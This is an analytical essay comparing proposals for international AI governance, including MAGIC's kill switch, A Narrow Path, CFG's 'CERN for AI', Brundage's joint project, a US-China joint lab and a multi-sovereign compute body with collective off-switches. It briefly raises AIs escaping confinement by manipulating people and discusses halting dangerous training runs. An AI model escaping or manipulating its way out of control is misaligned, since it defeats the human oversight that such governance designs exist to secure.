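The main new power is an emergency "kill switch". Regulators would look for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and order a company or its computing provider to stop a training run or withdraw a model. They would practise this regularly. In one of Miotti's examples, a government works with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. This is a real power to halt, but all the examples involve companies. MAGIC would maintain the emergency system and receive its alarms, so it would be among the first to hear of a danger from a model it was itself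 responsible for.

Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but they did not. The draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), bans the development of human-level AI and anticipates lower thresholds as algorithms improve. Its Article 6 commits countries only to negotiate in good faith over an international organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. The ban could therefore begin before countries agreed on votes, which is sensible if the danger is close. But countries would give up their right to train large models before they knew what say they would have in that organisation.

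A version of *Taking control* dated 30 September 2025 still recommends 10²⁴ FLOP and describes the 2023 summit as upcoming, so Miotti doesn't seem to have revised the design by then.

### A commission, a laboratory and a tribunal

In 2024, Miotti was the lead author of a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, which puts the halt before the institutions. In Phase 0, countries adopt national laws and policies intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) for 20 years. In Phase 1, they set up international institutions so that rivalry between states doesn't end the halt. Phase 2 is for developing the science needed for powerful AI that people can control.

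The plan divides MAGIC's jobs among an international commission, a joint laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development) and a tribunal. This division is itself an improvement, because nobody can overrule an organisation that both sets the threshold and runs the only laboratory above it. A separate commission can at least have different interests from the laboratory, and a tribunal could provide rulings by people who neither build the models nor pay for them.

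*A Narrow Path* also includes a voting rule. Wood (2024) reproduced it in *The Narrow Path*, in a set of questions and answers after a webinar with Miotti and others. An Executive Board, similar to the UN Security Council, would have permanent members who represent major member states and supranational organisations and can veto its decisions. A larger Council would elect the Board's other members by a two-thirds majority.

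These are written vetoes, so new members can't dilute them. A country's power would depend mostly on whether it counted as "major". The smaller countries would compete for the elected seats, and a group with more than a third of the Council's votes could keep any candidate out.

How a veto affects safety depends on what happens without a Board vote. A permanent member could hold GUARD back if each step needed the Board's approval, but could keep a dangerous training run going if the Board had to vote to stop it. A permanent member could also block any penalty against itself for secretly training a forbidden model.

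A member of the webinar's audience worried about this kind of enforcement, arguing that vetoes would make wide compliance impossible and marginalize other states economically. The questioner also blamed the veto for the failure to control nuclear weapons in 1946. Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust replied that governments could agree on a treaty with vetoes much faster than on one without them, and suggested a quick initial treaty for Phase 0 and a stronger one later.

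The history supports Whitfield on speed. The American plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the UN in 1946 would have removed the veto over punishing violators, and the Soviet Union strongly objected to that. The later treaty is the weak point, because its negotiators would have to persuade the major powers to give up vetoes they already had, and would probably have less to offer because the halt would already be in force.

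One reader of the plan's summary pointed out that the developer and the computing provider might hesitate to use the kill switch, because shutting down a model is expensive for them. The reader wanted a regulator to hold the switch, with companies free to sue if the regulator used it needlessly, and then concluded that the plan's proposed hardware controls probably amount to this. Another reader suggested that GUARD could raise money by selling shares and access to its models, as companies do. That might win over the industry, but it would give the laboratory an incentive to release models sooner.

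### Should any laboratory be exempt?

The case for a compute cap is that nobody knows how to build very powerful AI safely. If that's true, it is strange to exempt anyone, because a model that its developers can't control is dangerous in a multinational laboratory for the same reasons as in a company's data centre. Governments will want to cross the cap's threshold for their own projects if it is so low that doing so is clearly harmless, but if it is high enough that crossing it might be catastrophic, MAGIC shouldn't cross it either.

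*International Agreements on AI Safety* takes this side. It cites MAGIC but proposes a treaty with a compute threshold and no exemption for an international research institute. Better security doesn't remove the problem, because guards and isolated networks mostly protect against theft. Wood notes that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks, and that some AIs might escape any confinement, perhaps by manipulating people. Wood would rather forbid some experiments until they are clearly safe.

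The best reply is that MAGIC would have no competitors. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that safer designs cost more and perform worse, so unsafe ones win in a race, whereas a monopoly can proceed slowly. There would also be fewer attempts to build AGI. If each project had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe from five projects would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

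One laboratory making five attempts is as dangerous as five laboratories making one each, if every attempt carries the same risk. The number of dangerous training runs matters more than the number of organisations, so MAGIC is safer only if it stops when it should. That depends on who judges when to stop, which Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify.

Another argument for an exemption is that a permanent ban gives nobody a way to learn how to build powerful AI safely. Researchers could do a lot with smaller models, but a method that works at 10²⁴ FLOP might fail at 10²⁶, and at some point somebody would have to try it. MIRI's proposal partly addresses this by letting its joint technical body authorise certain specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. Each run needs its own permission, which depends on its purpose. MAGIC's exemption would be much easier to defend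 if an outside body similarly had to approve each step up in capability.

Including a joint laboratory could make a treaty easier or harder to agree on. A ban that applies to everyone is easier to explain to a suspicious government than one that exempts the joint laboratory. But a share in what the laboratory produces is one of the main reasons for a poorer country to sign.

### The risks of a monopoly

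Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, looked at a smaller monopoly, in which the West would merge its AGI development into one project. It finds the overall effect very unclear. Forethought tentatively guesses that centralising would be bad, because it would increase the risk that a few people gain too much power. It therefore recommends work on making things go better, whether the West has one project or several, over work on making a single project more likely.

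The worry is more serious for MAGIC in that it would have no legal rival anywhere, whereas a single Western project would still have Chinese rivals. If a small group took control of MAGIC, nobody else would have comparable AI to resist with. The risk is smaller in another respect, because MAGIC's members could include governments that distrust each other and would watch for a takeover. For that to work, they would need access to the laboratory and some power to stop it, and Hausenloy and colleagues promise most members neither. A different remedy, which appears in later proposals for a "CERN for AI", is to separate the capability to build a model from the power to use it.

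Another question in Wood's collection was about the order of the phases. The questioner feared that one or two states or people might already dominate the world by the time *A Narrow Path* addressed concentrated power. Whitfield answered that work on Phase 1 could start early, but that the halt had to come first, and that governments that had achieved it could stand up to the big technology companies. This is a reasonable answer about companies, but it doesn't help if the power ends up with the governments themselves or with the laboratory they share.

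A monopoly might also slow down safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede this, saying that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. A single project wouldn't necessarily be slower at building capable models, because it could pool everyone's chips. Forethought weighs that speedup against more bureaucracy and less innovation, and doesn't know which effect is larger. Supporters of MAGIC partly want slower progress in capability, but slower safety research is a drawback even for them, since MAGIC's own rule makes the laboratory wait for safety research before it can build anything more powerful.

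Work outside MAGIC would make up some of the difference. Researchers anywhere could still study models below the threshold, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect outside groups to work on understanding how models work internally and on proving limits to what they can do. They also suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Rival teams could then check each other's safety claims, which would be useful in a project with no outside judge. But each extra site would be another place where a model could be stolen, and if the laboratories competed for money or prestige, they could restart the race that MAGIC was supposed to end.

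## Two designs called "CERN for AI"

Two later plans keep MAGIC's idea of one large shared project but drop the worldwide ban on competitors. Both are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded in 1954. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, is the more detailed plan and proposes a European laboratory. *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, written in late 2024 by Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, sketches a single American-led project that would build the most capable AI while spreading the decisions about it widely.

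The designers of these projects know one another's work. CFG thanks Brundage and Belfield for their comments, and Brundage thanks Belfield, Hausenloy and one of the CFG researchers. Their plans therefore shouldn't count as independent opinions when they agree.

### What CFG would build

CFG's goal is "trustworthy general-purpose AI", meaning reliable systems that can handle many kinds of task. This is less demanding than AGI, but CFG wants a laboratory that could one day advance the most capable models in the world. It estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The think tank's earlier report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), gave the same budget and suggested one central hub for researchers and one to five separate sites for the computers.

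The laboratory would run its research in two ways. Some programmes would follow the model of ARPA, the American agency behind the early internet. A Programme Director would get funding and wide freedom to assemble outside teams for five to seven years. Other programmes would use in-house staff, often under strict security. A large general-purpose model would probably be one of these, because it needs a team that works together for years and may produce knowledge that attackers could use.

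### A board of governments

A Member Representative Board would have ultimate control, and each country would nominate one political representative to it. CFG prefers politicians to scientists or business leaders because AI is already political, and it expects that governments without open control would seek influence covertly. Companies could help fund and advise the laboratory but would have no vote.

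The board would appoint and replace the Executive Director, choose the first members of two expert boards, set the terms of membership and approve "significant" decisions to scale up or release models. It would receive a quarterly report and stay out of daily operations. CFG models this on the European Space Agency, where a council of member states sets strategy and a Director General runs the agency.

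Each country's nominee for representative would need the approval of a supermajority. CFG wants this rule for efficiency and broad support, but the rule would also let a blocking minority keep out a representative it found difficult. CFG doesn't say who would cast that country's votes until a nominee was approved.

CFG also suggests a seat for the European Commission, which would break ties. Its vote would matter only for decisions that need a simple majority, because a proposal that needs two thirds of the votes fails if it gets exactly half. Even then, votes of unequal weight rarely produce an exact tie.

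### How much a contribution buys

Votes on the board "could be partly weighted" by each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. CFG does not specify the weighting formula or the supermajority threshold, so readers cannot tell from the blueprint who would have a veto.

If a fraction *w* of the votes is allocated in proportion to budget contributions and the *n* members share the rest equally, a country that pays a share *s* of the budget has a share *ws* + (1 − *w*)/*n* of the votes. Country A in the five-country example pays 40% of the budget. If half of the votes are allocated by contribution, A has 30% of the total and needs a partner to block a two-thirds decision. If three quarters are, A has 35% and can block it alone. A gains this veto once *w* exceeds two thirds.

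A single country would find it much harder to get a veto in CFG's laboratory. If every state in the EU and the wider European Economic Area joined, along with the three other founders CFG suggests (the UK, Switzerland and Canada), the laboratory would have 33 members. With *w* at two thirds, a country paying 20% of the budget would then have about 14% of the votes, and it would take three such countries to block a two-thirds decision.

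The formula also has to account for EU money, which CFG expects to be one of the main sources of funding. If votes depend only on what countries pay, the EU could be the largest contributor yet hold only a tie-breaking seat. If the EU's money also counts towards votes, the Commission could become the most powerful member of a board that CFG designed for national governments.

### The director and the experts

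Five directors would run the laboratory, with responsibility for general management, research, infrastructure, security and operations. They would make all internal decisions together, but the Executive Director could overrule, appoint and dismiss the other four. CFG considers this essential for efficiency. The directors would need the governments' permission to add layers of management, a rule meant to protect the Programme Directors' freedom.

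The Executive Director would have no authority over the two expert boards. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's most important strategic choices and publish parts of its findings, without interference from management. It would also advise on which programmes to start. Its members would propose their own successors, whom the governments would have to accept.

The Scaling and Deployment Board is the closest thing in the design to a safety authority. It would advise the governments and the directors on scaling up programmes and distributing models, and help the directors write a Safety and Security Framework, which the governments would approve. As in other safety frameworks, if a model passed a certain level of ability in synthetic biology, for example, the laboratory might have to monitor its use more closely and guard its weights better.

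The governments would appoint the Scaling and Deployment Board's members at staggered intervals. A coalition that found the board too cautious could wait for members' terms to end and replace them with less cautious experts. This would be harder with the Mission Alignment Board, because the governments could reject a successor but not choose one. CFG doesn't say whether the governments could dismiss an expert early.

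The Scaling and Deployment Board's duties also conflict. It would help write the framework, share responsibility for daily compliance with the Director of Security, and then audit how well the laboratory had applied the framework, so it would partly be auditing itself. The Director of Security could lose the job at any time if the Executive Director disagreed.

### One large model from proposal to release

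Suppose a researcher wants the laboratory to build a general-purpose model that hospitals could trust. The table shows who would do what at each stage, on the most natural reading of CFG's text.

| Stage | Proposes | Advises | Audits | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the programme | The researcher, as a candidate Programme Director | A panel of outside experts and the Mission Alignment Board | Nobody yet | The directors |
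| Begin a large training run | Scaling and Deployment Board | Scaling and Deployment Board | Scaling and Deployment Board | The governments if the step is "significant", otherwise the directors |
| Continue the run | No new proposal needed | The panel and the Scaling and Deployment Board | Scaling and Deployment Board | In effect, the Executive Director |
| Release the model | Scaling and Deployment Board | Scaling and Deployment Board | Scaling and Deployment Board | The governments if the step is "significant", otherwise the directors |

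The early stages are the most carefully designed. The candidate would spend three months refining the plan with the panel, which would then recommend whether to go ahead. If the directors agreed, they would assign the programme to a security level, and the panel would keep evaluating it.

CFG doesn't define a "significant" scaling decision, although a limit in FLOP would have been easy to add. A training run with ten times the compute of the last one might go to the governments, or the directors might treat it as an internal matter. Unless the safety framework settles this, the directors will probably choose which scaling decisions the governments see.

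It's also unclear whether the Scaling and Deployment Board proposes decisions or only advises on them. CFG says the governments' board approves decisions "proposed by the Scaling and Deployment Board", but its description of the expert board mentions only "advisory recommendations". If only the experts can make proposals, they can stop a model by not proposing it, which is almost a power to approve. If the directors can also take proposals to the governments, a model may go ahead despite the experts' concerns. CFG says elsewhere that the expert boards provide guidance while the member countries keep ultimate control, so it probably intends the board only to advise.

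The laboratory could release its models in three ways, depending on how dangerous they are. It would publish the weights of safer models so that small firms could build on them. It would license the weights of riskier models to qualified companies, which would help pay for the programmes in return. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use those models only through its own service.

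This order makes sense, because control gets tighter as models become more capable. But CFG sets no higher voting threshold for handing over weights than for offering a service, even though only the service can be switched off. The governments would also not be neutral judges, because they might profit from a risky release they vote on. CFG expects that the service might earn more than the programmes cost and that members could share the benefits.

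### Who could stop a training run

Suppose a test halfway through the run suggests the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Scaling and Deployment Board could warn the directors and the governments, and the Mission Alignment Board could start an audit and publish some of it, but neither board could order the run to stop.

The Executive Director could stop the run but might not want to. The governments' clearest remedy would then be to appoint someone else. If that counts as a major decision, it needs a weighted supermajority, so the rule that favoured caution before the run would now let a minority that wants the run to continue keep the director in office.

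CFG relies heavily on openness to prevent this situation. It wants whistleblower protection, published safety assessments and disclosure of what models can do, even during training. Hiding information without a clear security reason could end a programme. These are good rules, because governments can't react to a test result they never hear about. But embarrassing a director into stopping takes time, and a determined one might finish the training run first. Some later designs give their safety bodies the power to approve or halt training.

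It was a more reasonable choice for a laboratory that would start well behind the leading companies. Its first models would probably be less dangerous than ones already on sale, so a strong power to halt would have been of little use. CFG expected the controls to become stricter later and proposed a separate document for that purpose.

### Changing the rules as models improve

The Responsible Governance Plan would list changes to the laboratory's governance and the events that trigger them. For instance, the laboratory might need widespread security clearances or more central control if models became useful enough to attackers, and more oversight if the stakes of a release grew large enough. CFG wants members to agree on these changes early so that they don't have to make them under tremendous pressure. The plan could fill the biggest gap in the design by giving the Scaling and Deployment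 Board a power to halt once models reach a certain level of ability.

CFG gives two accounts of who has to approve the plan. In describing the Mission Alignment Board, which would write the plan, CFG says both the governments and the Executive Director must approve it. In the section on the plan itself, CFG gives final approval to the governments and doesn't mention the director.

This apparent drafting slip changes who controls the laboratory. Under the first version, the Executive Director could veto new limits on their own power. The second version is clearly better. The director could still comment on a draft, and would probably know better than anyone whether it would work.

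Somebody has to decide whether a trigger has been met, and CFG doesn't assign this job. A test for dangerous biological knowledge can give a borderline result, and if the directors interpret it, they decide when their own freedom ends.

### Two counts for strategic decisions

For "strategic decisions", CFG suggests a double majority, which could require a supermajority of all members and a supermajority of the founding members. The founders would negotiate the thresholds later, whereas Forethought's design sets its founders' threshold at two thirds.

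The second count would probably add nothing at first, because every member would be a founder. It would start to matter as other members joined. Suppose there are 12 founders and 12 later members with equal votes, and both counts require two thirds. A proposal then needs the votes of 16 of the 24 members, including at least 8 of the 12 founders. Any five founders could block it, but it would take nine later members to do so. A proposal backed by all 12 later members and four founders would have the 16 votes but fail because too few founders supported it.

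CFG wants this protection so that new members can't dilute the original mission. It solves the problem from the first section, where a country lost its veto when another joined. But it also means that later members could pay as much as the founders and have much less power to block decisions. Countries that joined only as partial members, with access to less sensitive work, would not get the voting rights of full members.

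It is hard to tell how this rule fits with the weighted supermajority. CFG applies the weighted rule to "major" decisions and the double rule to "strategic" ones, but it doesn't say which kind a huge training run would be, or whether the double count would use weighted votes. Its examples of strategic decisions include "operational changes", which seems to conflict with the Executive Director's control over operations.

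CFG also wants the laboratory to be able to punish its members, which it thinks international organisations are bad at. A country could lose its votes for a time, or even its membership, for passing on technology without permission or for "deliberate obstruction" of the mission. CFG cites Russia's veto at the United Nations as a warning. But a government that blocked three training runs in a row because it thought them unsafe might also look obstructive to the others. Without a rule that protects votes cast on safety grounds, and with no indication of who would impose the penalties, a blocking minority might be afraid to use its votes.

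### Brundage's sketch

Brundage worries instead that AI already threatens to concentrate power, and that merging the leading projects could make this much worse. To address this, the proposal would have one project hold the strongest models, as one utility may run a region's electricity network, but give many people a say in how the project used them.

The project would begin with a small group of companies and countries. Brundage would like the United States to lead it, with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the countries that matter most for making chips, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The EU would have some kind of partnership. Brundage thinks the question of Chinese membership can't wait too long, and hopes that every country will eventually take part. The work has four overlapping steps:

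1. Build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. Pool safety research and agree on a plan for scaling up, including how much risk is acceptable.
3. Build AI well beyond human intelligence, with tests at agreed milestones.
4. Distribute the benefits, sometimes through weaker versions of the models.

Members could increase their commitment gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go up to 3%. Members could also sign a contract that takes effect only when enough others have signed, so that nobody has to commit alone.

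Brundage makes three suggestions for sharing decisions more widely. Governments and the public would have a say in the rules for how the AI behaves. These rules are in effect the model spec, which CFG doesn't assign to anyone. Governments and the public would also have a say in how much risk to accept at each step, such as whether to tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Decisions with higher stakes would need agreement from a wider range of people, much as an amendment to the US Constitution needs ratification by the states.

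Brundage's last idea, requiring broader agreement when the possible harm is greater, is the most useful. For example, a project could let its staff approve a small experiment, require a majority of members to approve offering a new model to the public, and require a large supermajority to approve releasing any weights. CFG's two kinds of supermajority are similar, but they aren't tied to the size of the possible harm.

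Security would help enforce this. Brundage wants data centres from which nobody could remove model weights without "a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved". A voting rule is more effective if a single director can't bypass it by taking the weights. The project would also make clear who can change a model's behaviour, and would replace leaders who deceived the public about it.

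Brundage doesn't say who would replace them. The post specifies no votes, thresholds or council, and gives no person or body explicit power to call a halt. If safety research fell behind, the project could slow down only for as long as its lead over outside rivals allowed. Brundage lists how the project would make big and small decisions among the questions the basic definition leaves open.

### A member with a secret project

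Brundage worries that a country or company with a secret AI project could vote to delay the shared one and use the time to catch up. CFG doesn't discuss this danger.

This is hard to prevent because a dishonest member will give the same reason as a cautious one, that the model needs more testing. The more strongly a charter favours caution, the easier it is for a cheating member to cause delays. In the five-country example, a rule that required 85% of the votes to approve a training run would let either A or B delay it indefinitely. Intelligence agencies might find the secret project, and Brundage notes that a suspicious silence from a country's scientists could be a clue, but the cheating member might already have delayed the joint project by then.

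Brundage's tentative solution is to give some decisions to randomly chosen people, who would have no stake in any particular project and would want humanity to do well. The panel's size affects how easily one country could block a decision. Suppose a country with a secret project has a fifth of the population from which the joint project draws its panel, approval needs two thirds, and every panellist from that country obeys their government. A panel of 12 would have about a 7% chance of including the five people needed to block approval. For a panel of 100, the chance of including the necessary 34 would be less than 0.1%.

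The obvious weakness of random selection is that most people know very little about AI. Panel members would depend on expert briefings, which would give a lot of influence to whoever chose the experts. A panel seems well suited to deciding how much risk the public should bear, since this is mostly a question of values, but poorly suited to determining whether a particular model exceeds that risk. Governments that had paid billions might also refuse to be bound by the decisions of a hundred randomly chosen people.

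### Bureaucracy and the lowest common denominator

A more familiar objection is that a project run by many governments would be slow and timid. Brundage considers this a serious concern and answers "It could be!" to the question of whether the project would become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. Voting rules could also create a "lowest-common denominator" tendency, in which the group does only what its least willing member accepts.

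In an AI project, the member least willing to agree could be the most careful or the most reckless, depending on whether the vote is to proceed or to pause. Suppose three members would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to one in a thousand, one in ten thousand and one in a million. If every step forward needs unanimity, the project can proceed only while the risk is no higher than one in a million, but if a pause needs unanimity, it continues until the risk exceeds one in a thousand. Brundage wants some of the caution that comes from requiring agreement to proceed, and calls it "part of the point" of the project, but thinks too much of it could prevent anything from getting done.

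CFG is more worried about interference, because governments that controlled the money for individual programmes might favour projects that helped their own industries. It also argues that public bodies often check the wrong things. For example, an auditor may know how a small team spent its budget while nobody can explain why the larger programme exists. CFG blames added bureaucracy for a decline at DARPA, formerly ARPA.

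This is why CFG keeps the governments out of daily work and gives the Executive Director so much power. That is reasonable for hiring, buying equipment and choosing between research ideas, where a bad decision costs some money, but much less so for a dangerous training run, which the same director could keep going. A charter could let the director make the first kind of decision quickly and require outside approval for the second. CFG's design partly does this, but doesn't clearly separate the two kinds.

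The evidence for the objection is mixed. CFG presents EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries run shared supercomputers, as a warning about unclear governance. However, in the passage CFG cites, the European Court of Auditors reports that EuroHPC blamed its recruitment problems on having few administrative staff and a shortage of specialists. It had 36 staff after adding 21. CFG also praises the UK's AI Safety Institute for cutting through red tape, but that institute answers to only one government.

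The original CERN is a better test, and it succeeded. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories, attribute this partly to its governing body, where each country has both a scientific and a political delegate. CFG's design would have only political delegates, with experts on separate advisory boards rather than in the body that makes the decisions. However, a physics laboratory rarely has to decide whether a result is too dangerous to share, so CERN's governments have had less to disagree about than an AGI project's would.

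Brundage also asks how to close the project down gracefully if it fails, a sensible question that most designers avoid. For a joint AGI project, this would include deciding who gets the weights.

### What the EU has set up

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, adopted the idea early and said in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words" by giving the name to a series of supercomputer sites and to what was largely a bundle of research grants.

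Their criticism also applies to parts of CFG's blueprint. Hoos and Irgens want an organisation created by treaty, funded only by public money and not directly controlled by the Commission. CFG would accept private money, might give the Commission a seat, and prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body under EU law.

The main argument for CFG's choice is speed. EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. According to Seifert, who wrote a history of CERN's founding in response to the debate, CERN took almost four and a half years to go from the first public proposal to full ratification. A treaty would be harder for a later Commission or government to undo. But AI has changed greatly in less than four and a half years, so a project created by treaty might need to be redesigned as soon as it started.

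Seifert was also replying to Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who had apparently dismissed CFG's proposal because its researchers lacked academic standing in AI. Seifert answers that persistence and political skill mattered more than prestige in founding CERN. That's fair, and the blueprint's lack of voting thresholds is a better reason to criticise it than its researchers' credentials.

By the end of 2026 the EU had several large AI initiatives, none of which matched CFG's design:

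- AI factories are hubs that use EuroHPC's supercomputers to develop AI models, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. CFG notes that EuroHPC uses partly weighted voting for some decisions. These are decisions about shared machines, and the users train their own models. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's eight supercomputers, compared with Microsoft's reported target of 1.8 million.
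- Gigafactories are much larger computing sites. The EU opened a call for seven of them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). CFG expected public and private investors to share the costs, and the EU to control only as much of the computing as public money had paid for.
- IPCEI-AI is an industrial programme of 19 EU countries. Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, put its budget at over €10 billion.
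- RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, aims to give researchers better access to AI.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had the highest hopes for RAISE. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy* argued that RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI and should be independent of the Commission, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking, so that it could pay competitive salaries and avoid the usual bureaucracy. In October 2026, the Commission launched RAISE as a scheme through which contributors can pledge models, computing, data or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first contributors. The scheme may help many scientists, but companies that lend researchers their models still decide how to train the next ones.

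EFAI, Europe's new joint laboratory, comes closer. Libnanews describes it as a non-profit, and it mixes public and private resources, as CFG recommended. Its initial funding is about a thirtieth of what CFG thought necessary for the first three years. Its seven countries should find it easier to agree than a board of 33 would. The private partners are a harder problem, because they may be providing most of the initial money, but under CFG's rules they could only advise the laboratory, not vote.

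## Projects shared by the United States and China

A country can lose an occasional vote in a European laboratory with little worry, because the other members are unlikely to use the resulting model against it. The United States and China cannot assume this about each other. If they share a project as equals, neither can safely let the other outvote it, and each must assume the other might cheat. Belfield thought a joint project with China was neither feasible nor desirable, but a few designers have tried to design one that would work.

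### One laboratory, two chief executives

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging two of the most successful American and Chinese AI companies, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each country would contribute researchers, knowledge and intellectual property. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the laboratory, which could quickly own more computing power than anyone else. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, write about "transformative AI", meaning systems that could guarantee military and economic dominance, rather than AGI.

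The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split roughly equally the computing power that runs finished models (inference compute), because even the best model in the world is of little use to a country that can run 10,000 times fewer copies of it than its rival.

An earlier essay, Goldstein and Salib's *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), sets out its rules for control in two sentences. An American and a Chinese chief executive would run the joint company together. The two governments would take equal shares of the profits as tax revenue and have "equal governance control". Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that many details remain open, including who would sit on the board, whether each side would have a veto, what would happen if the chief executives disagreed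 and where the computers would be.

The location of the data centres could matter more than the board. If the main data centre were in Texas, the American government could cut off its power regardless of the charter, and China could only object. If each country had half of the machines, either government could cripple a training run by switching off its half, so each would have a physical veto. But each could also keep its half and continue alone.

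The two countries would probably not control deployment jointly. Goldstein and Salib want both superpowers to possess powerful AI, which suggests that each would hold its own copy of the weights. The partners might then have a veto over the next training run, but neither could stop the other from deploying the existing model, adapting it for military use or publishing it. The laboratory could avoid this problem by keeping the weights and running both versions as a service, but whichever country hosted the service could cut off the other.

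### Why sharing might end the race

The March essay compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. In its analogy, a runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should call off the race if they can.

Suppose that, compared with the present balance of power, winning the race would leave a country better off by *W*, losing would leave it worse off by *L*, and sharing AI would leave it better off by *B*. A country with a probability *p* of winning does better by racing only if *pW* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *B*, which means *p* > (*L* + *B*)/(*L* + *W*). If losing is four times as bad as winning is good (*L* = 40 and *W* = 10) and sharing is worth 5, the country should race only if it is more than 90% sure of winning, so two evenly matched rivals should both prefer to share.

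This is a good argument if the two countries are evenly matched, but the United States may not think they are. Goldstein and Salib themselves thought that the best publicly known Chinese model was a generation behind the best American one. A president who thought the United States had a 95% chance of winning the race would keep racing.

They also answer the objection that the AI race has no finish line, so a larger lead may bring ever larger rewards. They argue that in such a race the first steps away from a tie are worth the least and the opponent can match them, so the side already ahead gains the most from racing. But a government that plans ahead will value the first step for the later ones it makes possible, so a tie may be less stable than they suggest.

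Goldstein and Salib reject arms control as an alternative to a joint laboratory because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals. Sharing is easier with AI than with weapons, since copying a model costs almost nothing and the leading country can help the other catch up at once. However, the leader could share its second-best model and keep the best one secret. A joint laboratory solves this problem as long as it is the best in the world, because both countries then know that they have the best model.

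Goldstein and Salib's plan requires the joint laboratory to stay ahead of all others, which would be hard because the plan doesn't forbid other frontier laboratories, as MAGIC's moratorium would. If Google or a Chinese company outside the project overtook the joint laboratory, one government would again have AI that the other lacked. Goldstein and Salib also expect less pressure to neglect safety once the two countries stop racing, but a joint laboratory with a competitor three months behind would still face that pressure. The plan includes no separate safety authority to resist it.

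The equal split of computing power would also be hard to achieve. If the laboratory had 10 units of inference compute, American organisations another 50 and Chinese organisations another 10, splitting only the laboratory's share would leave the United States with 55 units and China with 15. To equalise the totals, the United States would have to hand over or switch off much of its own hardware, or let China buy far more chips.

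### A compute organisation with many off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, assumes distrust and tries to use it. It builds on *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which described "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence in which the threat of sabotage by rivals would deter any state from an aggressive bid for AI dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack.

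The Multi-Sovereign strategy would add an institution, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, to gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few sites and coordinate the development of safe AI there. Research above a compute threshold would be allowed only under its supervision. Ideally, both superpowers would join, but the proposal suggests that European countries could start without them.

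At first the organisation would resemble the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created in 1951 to put the industries of recent enemies under common control. Its executive, the High Authority, had nine members who could not take instructions from any government and who made binding decisions by majority. A Council of national ministers had to approve some of the most important decisions, and an assembly could dismiss the whole High Authority. France proposed the Community in May 1950, and its institutions were at work by August 1952, in about half the time that CERN needed.

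The compute organisation would have a similarly fast executive, led by people the member states appoint for fixed terms. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. Later its main role would be monitoring, and countries would regain more of the computing power, perhaps under quotas that reflect population and need. The designer expects an equal split between the United States and China to fail, because the United States starts with far more computing power and other populous countries would resent being left out. It's not clear who would decide when the executive should give up its early powers.

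### Thirty percent of what?

The member states could vote to pause AI progress against the organisation's wishes, or use collective off-switches on the computers. A large minority would be enough for either. The strategy suggests about 30% for the off-switches, although it allows for a figure above 50%. The low threshold would prevent a majority of states from protecting a dangerous project and give smaller countries real power.

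The designer compares the power to pause with the Council's power over the High Authority. The two are only loosely similar, because ministers could withhold approval from certain proposals, but a third of them could not order the High Authority to stop work it had already begun.

The effect of letting 30% of votes switch off the project depends on how the organisation counts votes, which the strategy doesn't specify. With 20 members and one vote each, any six could switch it off, even if the United States and China both wanted it to continue. If votes followed contributions and each superpower had 30%, either could switch it off alone. If the two were the only members and had equal votes, either could do so at any threshold up to 50%, but a 51% threshold would require both to agree, making a halt much harder.

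There is also no rule for switching the computers back on. If the same minority can keep renewing a halt, work can continue only while the holders of more than 70% of the votes allow it.

The organisation's mild penalties, such as cutting a country's access to the most advanced models, would need fewer votes than severe ones, such as reducing its general computing power. A group too small to impose a severe penalty might get much the same result by using the off-switch, unless the charter limited that switch to real emergencies.

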